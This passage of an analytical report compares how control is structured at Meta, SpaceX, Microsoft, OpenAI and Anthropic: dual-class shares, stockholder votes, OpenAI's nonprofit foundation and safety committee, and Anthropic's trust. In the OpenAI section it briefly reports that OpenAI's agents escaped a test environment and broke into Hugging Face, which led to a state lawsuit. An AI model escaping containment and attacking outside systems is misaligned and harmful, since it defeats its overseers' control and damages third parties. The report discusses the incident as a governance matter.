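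His control of the board doesn't depend on that figure. The ten-vote Class B shares elect a majority of the directors on their own, so Musk keeps that majority as long as he holds most of the Class B stock, even if his stake in the company falls below the 1/11 threshold. He owned 93.6 percent of Class B before the listing, according to investingLive (2026). In principle, he could sell more than nine-tenths of those shares and still outvote the other Class B holders, provided that the shares he sold lost their extra votes and nobody else sold any. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected in a letter to SpaceX that buyers of the public shares would have little or no voice even as their economic stake grew (CII, 2026).

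Unlike Meta, SpaceX intends to use the exemptions for controlled companies. It warned investors that some directors may have conflicts because they work for Musk's other companies or sit on their boards, and that its charter lets him run competing businesses. Independent directors are meant to police such conflicts. Nasdaq still requires an independent audit committee, but that committee mainly oversees the accounts. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules on directors do not apply to it, and RTÉ reported that its own rules force some disputes with stockholders into arbitration.

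Microsoft, which builds its own AI models and invests in OpenAI, has the ordinary arrangement of one class of stock with one vote per share. Its founders gave up control long ago, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, owns well under 1 percent. No holder comes close to a majority, so Microsoft cannot claim the exemptions, and most of its directors must be independent. Nadella chairs the board, but he can't vote its members out. To replace them, a dissident investor would have to persuade large asset managers and many smaller holders, which is difficult but possible.

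### Stockholder proposals on AI and equal voting

Stockholders who cannot change the board can still put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are only requests, and a board can lawfully ignore one that passes. A majority vote still embarrasses directors, and at a company where each share carries one vote, it is also a warning that they might lose their seats. Meta's directors get no such warning on a proposal Zuckerberg opposes, because he has enough votes to defeat it even if every other stockholder supports it.

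Meta's stockholders voted on ten such proposals on 27 May 2026. The board opposed them all, and all failed. *Meta AGM Results* (2026), a newsletter post, subtracted Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from the opposition to each one, which assumes he voted against all ten. The counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) support that assumption. No proposal received more than 1.35 billion votes in favor, so he can't have cast his whole block for any of them, and there were far too few abstentions to include it.

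| What the proposal asked Meta to do | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on the risks of how it obtains and uses data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in its AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Study linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

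NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan sponsored the proposal for equal votes, which recommended phasing out the extra votes within about seven years. Meta's board replied that the present structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term, and that independent directors protect all stockholders. The board also opposed publishing vote results by share class, calling it unnecessary because stockholders could already see how many shares Zuckerberg owned. Stockholders can work out the outside vote from his holdings, as the newsletter did, but only by assuming how he voted.

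The results on AI reflect less well on outside investors. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, proposed an annual report on the risks to the company and to public welfare from improper use of outside data in Meta's AI. Two-thirds of the outside votes went against it, so it would have failed even under equal voting. None of the ten proposals was about how Meta tests its models for dangerous capabilities or decides whether to release them.

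Alphabet's meeting on 5 June followed the same pattern. Its stockholders voted on ten proposals, including requests about the board's oversight of AI, AI-generated misinformation and the use of data for AI, according to Boardroom Alpha (2026). All ten failed. The request to give each share an equal vote, whose text appears in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, won about 31 percent of the votes. If Page and Brin voted against it, as seems safe to assume, at least 73 percent of the remaining votes were in favor. An estimate that excludes all insiders' votes puts support at 96 percent.

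Outside investors at both companies want more power over the board, but Meta's results give little reason to think they would use it to make AI development more cautious.

### What ignoring proposals can cost

Child safety at Meta is a useful test because stockholders raised the issue for years before it became very expensive. Before the May 2026 meeting, supporters of the proposal on executives' pay circulated a warning, published by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2026). Its sponsors, who held more than $800 million of Meta's stock, pointed out that a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta in March to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms, and that over 2,000 other cases were pending. The proposal got 3.4 percent of the vote.

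The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting stockholder activists on the subject. The maximum is more than a fifth of Meta's 2025 operating income. Based on his economic stake, Zuckerberg would bear about $2.4 billion of that cost, and the other stockholders, who could not have outvoted him, would bear the remaining $15.6 billion or so.

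Only 11 percent of the outside votes backed the 2026 proposal, and it came too late to prevent the harm, so the votes don't support the conclusion that founder control cost those stockholders $15.6 billion. An earlier proposal, which asked Meta to report on targets for reducing harm to children, is better evidence for the critics. By its sponsors' estimate, more than half of the outside votes supported it in 2024. At a company with ordinary shares, directors who ignored such a result would have had some reason to worry about losing the next election.

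Still, the proposal was only for a report, and a company can publish targets without meeting them. At most, the proposal might have led directors to confront the problem sooner, and Meta might then have changed its products enough to reduce some of the later claims, though nobody can reliably estimate the effect. The consequences Meta faced came from juries and public authorities, whose power did not depend on Zuckerberg's votes.

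### The case for founder control

The best-known defense of founder control is Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani's article *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean a founder's belief that a plan will earn unusually high returns, when the founder cannot prove this to outsiders in advance. Because investors can't see what the founder sees, they may lose patience and replace the founder just before the plan would have paid off, and control protects the founder against that. Their example is Henry Ford, who quarreled with the backers of his early car companies and later insisted on running things his own way.

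On this account, a founder's control can benefit the other stockholders too, because if the plan works, they all share in the gains in proportion to their stock. People who buy low-vote shares also know what they are getting and can pay less for them. Goshen and Hamdani accept that a controller can abuse the position, for example by making the company do business with him on terms that favor him. They want courts to examine such deals closely but leave ordinary business decisions to the controller.

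Meta's spending on AI fits this theory well. Its stock lost $214 billion in value in October 2025, according to the sponsors of the equal-vote proposal, who blamed investors' alarm about uncontrolled AI spending. The sponsors presented the fall as a failure of governance. Goshen and Hamdani would see it as the kind of disagreement that founder control exists to settle in the founder's favor. Their theory assumes that the market can't yet judge the founder's plan, so a fall in the share price can't show who is right.

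Conventional boards also have a mixed record. A commentary in Mint notes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper. Founder control can help safety, because a founder who wants to delay a profitable model doesn't have to fear an investor revolt.

But the same founder can release a model over everyone's objections. Goshen and Hamdani's defense of founder control, like the case for courts deferring to boards, rests on investors' consent, so it works much better for a new kind of car than for a technology whose worst failures could harm the public.

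### The case for a time limit

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), grant that founder control may be good for a company when it first lists, but object to control that never ends. A founder who was the best person to lead the company at 30 may not be at 60, and the industry may have changed by then. Founders also tend to sell stock as they age, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes while keeping their votes. Zuckerberg is 42 and could control Meta for several more decades.

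Stockholders cannot rely on founders to give up control when it stops being useful. Suppose that equal voting would raise the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Meta's size, by 5 percent, or $75 billion. A founder with 13.5 percent of the stock would gain about $10 billion. If control is worth more than that to him, in influence, status or freedom to pursue his own projects, he will keep it, even though stockholders as a group would be better off with equal voting. A founder with a smaller stake would tolerate a larger loss to the company because he would bear less of it.

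Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose a sunset, under which the extra votes would expire perhaps ten or fifteen years after listing unless stockholders unconnected to the founder voted to extend them. Under a ten-year limit, Google's founders would have had to ask for an extension in 2014 and Zuckerberg in 2022.

In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies were worth more, relative to their assets, than similar single-class companies around the time they listed, but that this premium disappeared within about six to nine years. In *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar decline in value, and older dual-class companies also fell behind in profit margins, innovation and labor productivity.

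Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a more direct comparison in 2018. His staff examined 157 dual-class companies, with and without sunsets. Their valuations differed little at first, but seven or more years after listing, the companies with perpetual control traded at a substantial discount to those with sunsets.

None of this evidence comes from experiments, so other differences between companies may explain the results. Founders with exceptional prospects can demand more votes when they list, which may explain the early premium, and companies that accept a sunset may be better run in other ways. There are also large exceptions to the averages. Alphabet has been public for 22 years and Meta for 14, and both are among the most valuable companies in the world. The evidence makes a good case for letting outside stockholders reconsider founder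 control after a decade or so, but it doesn't show that they should always end it. It also measures only value to stockholders, so it doesn't show whether older founder-controlled companies take more risks with public safety.

At Meta, a sunset on the Class B shares' extra votes would not by itself give outside stockholders prompt control of the board. If the Class B shares fall below half of the total votes, Meta's charter automatically divides the directors into three groups, with one group elected each year, and only the board may fill vacancies. Stockholders would then need two annual elections to replace a majority of directors, unless the sunset also abolished the staggered terms.

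## How a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT. No OpenAI founder has voting power like Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta. The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that surpasses people at most tasks), benefits all of humanity. It can replace the company's directors without the investors' approval. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be deciding whether to replace themselves.

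### From nonprofit lab to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Because a nonprofit has no shares to sell, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money to develop its models. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in return for a portion of future profits, capped at 100 times that investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. Profits above the caps were to go to the nonprofit, which controlled the subsidiary's management and reserved the right to govern any AGI it built. The nonprofit's own activities shrank, and its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

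By 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares. Late that year they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company without profit caps. In December OpenAI proposed this change. The company would run its own affairs, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity for health care, education and science, with no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder.

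State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed two of them not to object to its restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, began a review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, ran his own. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general then negotiated a list of commitments with OpenAI, which completed the restructuring, known as the recapitalization, on 28 October 2025.

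Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose authors include lawyers at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the advocacy group Encode AI, had opposed the first plan. The table draws on the comparison in the campaign's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
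| Nonprofit's control of the business | Over its management | None | Appoints and removes directors, approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

The campaigners called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. That seems fair. The attorneys general preserved most of what the 2024 plan would have abolished, but the nonprofit still gave up control over ordinary business decisions, so the mission no longer has to come first in all of them.

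### Who owns the company

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The percentages have probably fallen since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). If all of that money bought new shares, existing stakes shrank by about a seventh, leaving the Foundation with about 22 percent, worth some $190 billion. According to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, the Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI's Nonprofit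 Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*).

### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and doesn't depend on these percentages. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, this stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, whom it can also remove. Elon Musk's Class B shares at SpaceX work similarly, but they elect only a majority of the board.

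According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation also lets investors remove directors by a two-thirds vote of stockholders, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of nine, that is three directors a year.

A two-thirds vote would be hard to win against the Foundation's wishes. Suppose it votes a fraction *f* of the shares against a removal. The fraction of everyone else's votes that the challengers need is then

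(2/3) / (1 − *f*).

To remove a director, investors need 90 percent of the other votes if the Foundation holds 26 percent, and about 85 percent if it holds 22 percent. With the shareholdings at closing, they could not have succeeded without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so investors cannot use the removal power to put their own people on the board. They might still use it to punish a director who had blocked a profitable model, and that possibility may make directors more reluctant to block one.

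Investors can't take away the Foundation's rights by amending the company's charter, because any charter or bylaw change that would harm the Class N rights in particular needs the Foundation's written approval. OpenAI Group also needs that approval to change its stated mission or its governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, and to issue more Class N stock or most new stock that could vote in director elections.

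But the Foundation can give up control voluntarily. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to relinquish the Class N stock. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission or a material cut in its Class N rights, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The notice gives him time to go to court but not the power to veto the change.

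### The rule that safety comes before profit

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance the mission against stockholders' returns, and *Drakes Landing* showed that courts give them wide latitude to do so. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission and disregard stockholders' financial interests, according to the California memorandum. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because investors needed good news would violate the charter.

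The rule is less strict than it looks, because OpenAI ties its mission closely to its commercial success. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, explained in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation can spend on its charitable work. A director could therefore argue that releasing a model early serves humanity because people benefit from using it and because it makes the Foundation richer. A court would struggle to distinguish that argument from an ordinary profit motive.

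The rule's limits are also uncertain, because OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule did not explicitly cover other issues where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

Some critics also object that OpenAI deleted the word "safely" from its mission. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in The Conversation, found the change in a tax form covering 2024. The wording on a tax form matters less than the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI agreed with California to leave that purpose unchanged through the recapitalization. The deletion may reflect the company's priorities, but it didn't change the directors' legal duties.

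### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so the company's board cannot dissolve it. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds and the company's staff consider it safe enough.

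OpenAI has not published either of the two documents that define the details. One is a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024. The other is a contract, between the Foundation and the company, that was to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the contract to California's attorney general.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He said requests for more information had also delayed other models. He gave few details, so outsiders can't tell how long the delays were or how serious the risks were.

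Halting releases can't prevent harm that a model does before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's responsibilities include model development, so it could presumably have demanded safer testing. But there is no public record of whether anyone had told it about the earlier warning signs.

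The full Foundation board can also change the committee's authority, though it must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change. The committee's independence from the company therefore depends on how independent the Foundation board is.

### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation had eight directors when the recapitalization closed: Bret Taylor as chair, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also joined the company's board. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, only D'Angelo still has a seat. The OpenAI Foundation announced that two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September.

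Kolter and Christiano are therefore the only Foundation directors without a vote on the company's board. To dismiss one of the company's directors over the mission, they would need a majority of the Foundation's board, which is six votes if all eleven take part. At least four of those votes would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board.

The commitments to the attorneys general bar Kolter from the company's board while he chairs the committee. He can still attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they are told about safety and security. He therefore knows much of what the directors know but does not have their duty to stockholders.

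Christiano also attends company board meetings as a non-voting observer and sits on the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

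OpenAI appointed Christiano to meet a commitment to have a second Foundation-only director within a year. California's version of the commitment called for at least one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, which most naturally means that someone would give up a company seat. OpenAI instead added a new director and left everyone else in place. The appointment fits Delaware's version, which doesn't specify a current director, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical advocacy page from October 2026, accepts that OpenAI met the minimum. Moving a current director would have left eight of ten Foundation directors on both boards instead of nine of eleven, so Christiano's expertise probably matters more than the tiny difference in overlap.

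OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because a wholly separate board would learn less about the company and depend more on what its managers chose to report. But the overlap also defeats much of the purpose of having two boards. The directors owe their duties to the mission in one role and must weigh stockholders' returns in the other, and they may have to switch between the two on the same day. California's remedy is annual training on these duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps teach.

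### Financial interests and missing information

Critics point to business ties as well as the overlap. *OpenAI Report Card* lists ties that emerged largely from evidence in Musk's lawsuit. By its account, Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo both held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

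None of this proves that a director favored his own investments, and directors can step out of decisions they have a stake in. But OpenAI has not published its conflict of interest policy, so outsiders can't check whether directors stepped out. The company promised a majority of independent directors, but as at Meta, the board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only director on OpenAI's payroll.

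The Foundation has its own financial interest. No stockholder can claim its money, but almost all of its wealth is OpenAI stock, and its warrant pays out only if the share price rises very fast. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee toward speed. If a delay cut the share price by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose $1.9 billion on an equity stake of $190 billion, more than the $1 billion it pledged in March 2026 to give away over the following year.

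The committee may also lack the staff to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them. Taylor had testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the company on safety. It supports the critics' suspicion that the directors see the Foundation mainly as a way to give money away.

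The same campaigners checked 20 of the commitments. They rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because they found no public evidence otherwise. They found potential breaches of three, on the mission-only rule, the Foundation's resources and the independence of directors. The other four, which include the company's first annual public report on its progress toward the mission, were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The tally is a partisan judgment, but either side can see from the eight presumptions how much of the arrangement the public has to take on trust.

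### What the attorneys general can do

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities in the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has similar authority over charities that operate or hold assets in California. In principle, either attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for keeping company directors who undermine the mission, or for allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

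The California memorandum is a contract that adds to these general powers. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes under it, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter. He can hire experts to review major transactions at the Foundation's expense. This arrangement meets Bovens's definition of accountability better than any power stockholders have at Meta, because an outsider can demand an explanation from the people in control and then take them to court. Its weakness is that it relies on two state officials with many other duties choosing to act on behalf of everyone on Earth.

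California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI soon afterwards, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

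The suit is a serious consequence, but the laws cited on its first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, which a state can use against businesses with no charitable parent. It therefore does not yet test whether an attorney general will enforce the Foundation's charitable duties. Delaware does not seem to have brought a similar case, although Jennings said in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

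### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed to go public. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* explains that a confidential filing lets regulators review a company's disclosures before the public sees them. OpenAI hadn't decided when to list and warned that it "may be a while".

A listing would require OpenAI to publish its charter and finances and report significant dealings with its own directors. Investors and critics could then examine conflicts that have so far emerged mainly through litigation. OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company because the Foundation alone chooses its directors. However, its commitments to the attorneys general would still require a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, compensation and nominating committees.

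A listing would also make it easier for stockholders to sue. To enforce the balancing duty, they now need a 2 percent stake, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. After a listing, they would need only $2 million worth of shares. An investor could use that right to argue either that the directors gave the mission too much weight or that they gave it too little.

If OpenAI sold new shares, the Foundation's stake would shrink and its allies on the board would become easier to remove. With the Foundation's stake at 15 percent, challengers would still need 78 percent of the other votes, down from 85 percent, and the Foundation would still name the successors.

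The larger risk is that the Foundation agrees to weaken its rights because the bankers or new investors want it to. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing. A listing doesn't end either automatically, and the Foundation can refuse to give them up, but nine of the eleven people who would decide are also directors of the company that wants to list.

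## How a trust and seven founders share control of Anthropic

Anthropic separates the job of choosing directors from that of being one, whereas at OpenAI nearly everyone who chooses the directors is also a director. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of its seven directors. But when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders gained joint control of a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other questions. The trustees and the founders can each block the other in some disputes, but it is much less clear whether the founders could get rid of the trust.

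### Five classes of stock

Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. Trading opened at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The buyers got Class A stock, one of five classes described in the company's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on 26 October.

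| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing most of the directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
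| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

Some very large owners hold Class N stock, which keeps them out of those votes. Amazon and Google both hold it, and each had a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the listing, according to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO*. A Class N share generally becomes a voting share if its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. The partners can still put pressure on Anthropic as suppliers, because it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

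The design has precedents. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares it with that of the New York Times, where a family trust controls the class of stock that elects most of the directors.

### The founders' share

Founder LLC's seven members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah.

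The Class F share gains votes whenever the company issues more voting stock. If all other stockholders together have *V* votes on a general matter, it carries

(0.501 / 0.499) × *V* ≈ 1.004 × *V*.

The founders gain about 1,004 votes for every thousand new Class A shares, so their majority doesn't depend on how much of the company they own.

The seven founders together own about 10 percent of Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the votes on each founder's own Class A shares at 1.6 percent of the total, but if all seven vote alike, they command roughly 61 percent of the general vote. They have pledged 80 percent of their Anthropic equity to charity, though they could keep the votes on shares they give away. Dario Amodei already votes 4.6 million shares that charitable funds hold.

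Unlike Musk or Zuckerberg, Anthropic's chief executive can't control the vote alone. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four of them can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. This is perhaps a weak check on the chief executive, since the seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. If they can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question while all seven vote, but they could if one left and the other six split evenly.

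### When the founders leave

A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The founders' control ends only after membership stays below three for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If only three members remain, two of them can direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. The Straits Times reports that the member count includes founders' successors, so this control could outlast the original seven.

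Public stockholders would then decide general matters, but they still wouldn't control the board. KSL reports that the directors would serve staggered three-year terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzed the filing in his newsletter thezvi, expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point.

### Who the trustees are and what they can find out

The trust has five voting trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023 after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Shah still chairs the trust. The current trustees also include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

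Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. Before they appoint anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The lawyers said the short terms were meant to make trustees evaluate one another often. Short terms also make it easy to drop a colleague who causes trouble.

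Anthropic calls the trustees financially disinterested because the arrangement is meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company. Neither Anthropic's 2023 account of the arrangement nor its lawyers' account includes the trustees' pay. A large fee could make a trustee less independent, because they would have a reason to avoid a fight that might make them lose the position.

The company's directors are allowed to own its stock. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and Anthropic's lead independent director, has 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A donor-advised fund he established, which holds money for charity, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in stock.

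Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Under the 2023 terms, the company must also give the trustees advance notice of certain major actions. These rights are broad, but trustees who do not work at the company have to know what to ask about. Trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

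### How the trust gained its majority

Under the original plan, the trust would elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It said it chose a gradual approach partly to have a chance to correct an experimental structure, and partly because young companies work better when fewer people have a say.

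On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. In a statement quoted by the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, Anthropic said that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. The trustees may have been entitled to that majority about 17 months earlier. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page with machine-checked entries, dates the full phase-in of their appointment powers to November 2024.

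Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. According to KSL, it has used the exemption for such companies to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating and governance committee, which normally vets board candidates. Anthropic created the trust so that directors would answer to someone besides investors, and the trust's power now allows a founder to sit on that committee. This matters less than it otherwise would because the trustees have the final say on four seats.

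### If the trust's directors want to dismiss the chief executive

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly because they have power only over directors. The four directors they elect can dismiss him without the other three directors or a stockholder vote, because four of seven directors are both a quorum and a majority under Delaware's default rules. If the other three oppose the dismissal, all four must support it. If one of the four refuses, the trustees could replace that director, and the new board could vote again.

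It might not be that simple. Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove these directors, and Mowshowitz describes one of the four seats as trickier than the others. If the trustees couldn't rely on that seat, they would have only three dependable votes.

The founders might also be able to change the voting rules before any dismissal. By default, Delaware law lets stockholders amend a company's bylaws without the board's agreement, and a bylaw can require more than a simple majority of directors to approve a decision. Unless Anthropic's charter prevents it, the founders could use their 50.1 percent to require that five directors approve a dismissal.

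Amodei might keep his board seat even after losing his job, because the founders decide who fills it. He would probably also keep his vote in Founder LLC, unless the directors had removed him for cause. His successor would then report to a board that included him, and he and his co-founders would still control the general stockholder vote. The directors would also have to worry, as OpenAI's did in 2023, about how many employees would leave with him.

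### If the founders oppose the trust's directors

The founders have no vote on the trust's four board seats, however many other votes they control. They can still argue with the trustees, and the company's directors and chief executive can influence who becomes a trustee.

Under Delaware's default rules, only the trust can remove its directors without cause, but stockholders as a whole can ordinarily remove any director for cause, which usually means serious misconduct. With 50.1 percent of the general vote, the founders might be able to do this unless the charter forbids it. The trust would then choose the replacement, so the founders would gain little unless the trustees backed down.

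Another option would be a lawsuit. The trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust's terms. They would presumably have to show that the trustees had violated those terms, which is much harder than showing that the trustees had chosen an unwelcome director.

The founders have more power over decisions that need approval from both the board and the stockholders, such as most mergers, a sale of the company or a charter amendment. They can veto a decision that the trust's directors support, though those directors can also block one the founders want by refusing to propose it. But delaying a model's release doesn't ordinarily need a stockholder vote, so four directors voting together could overrule the founders on the board.

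### If someone wants to amend or end the trust

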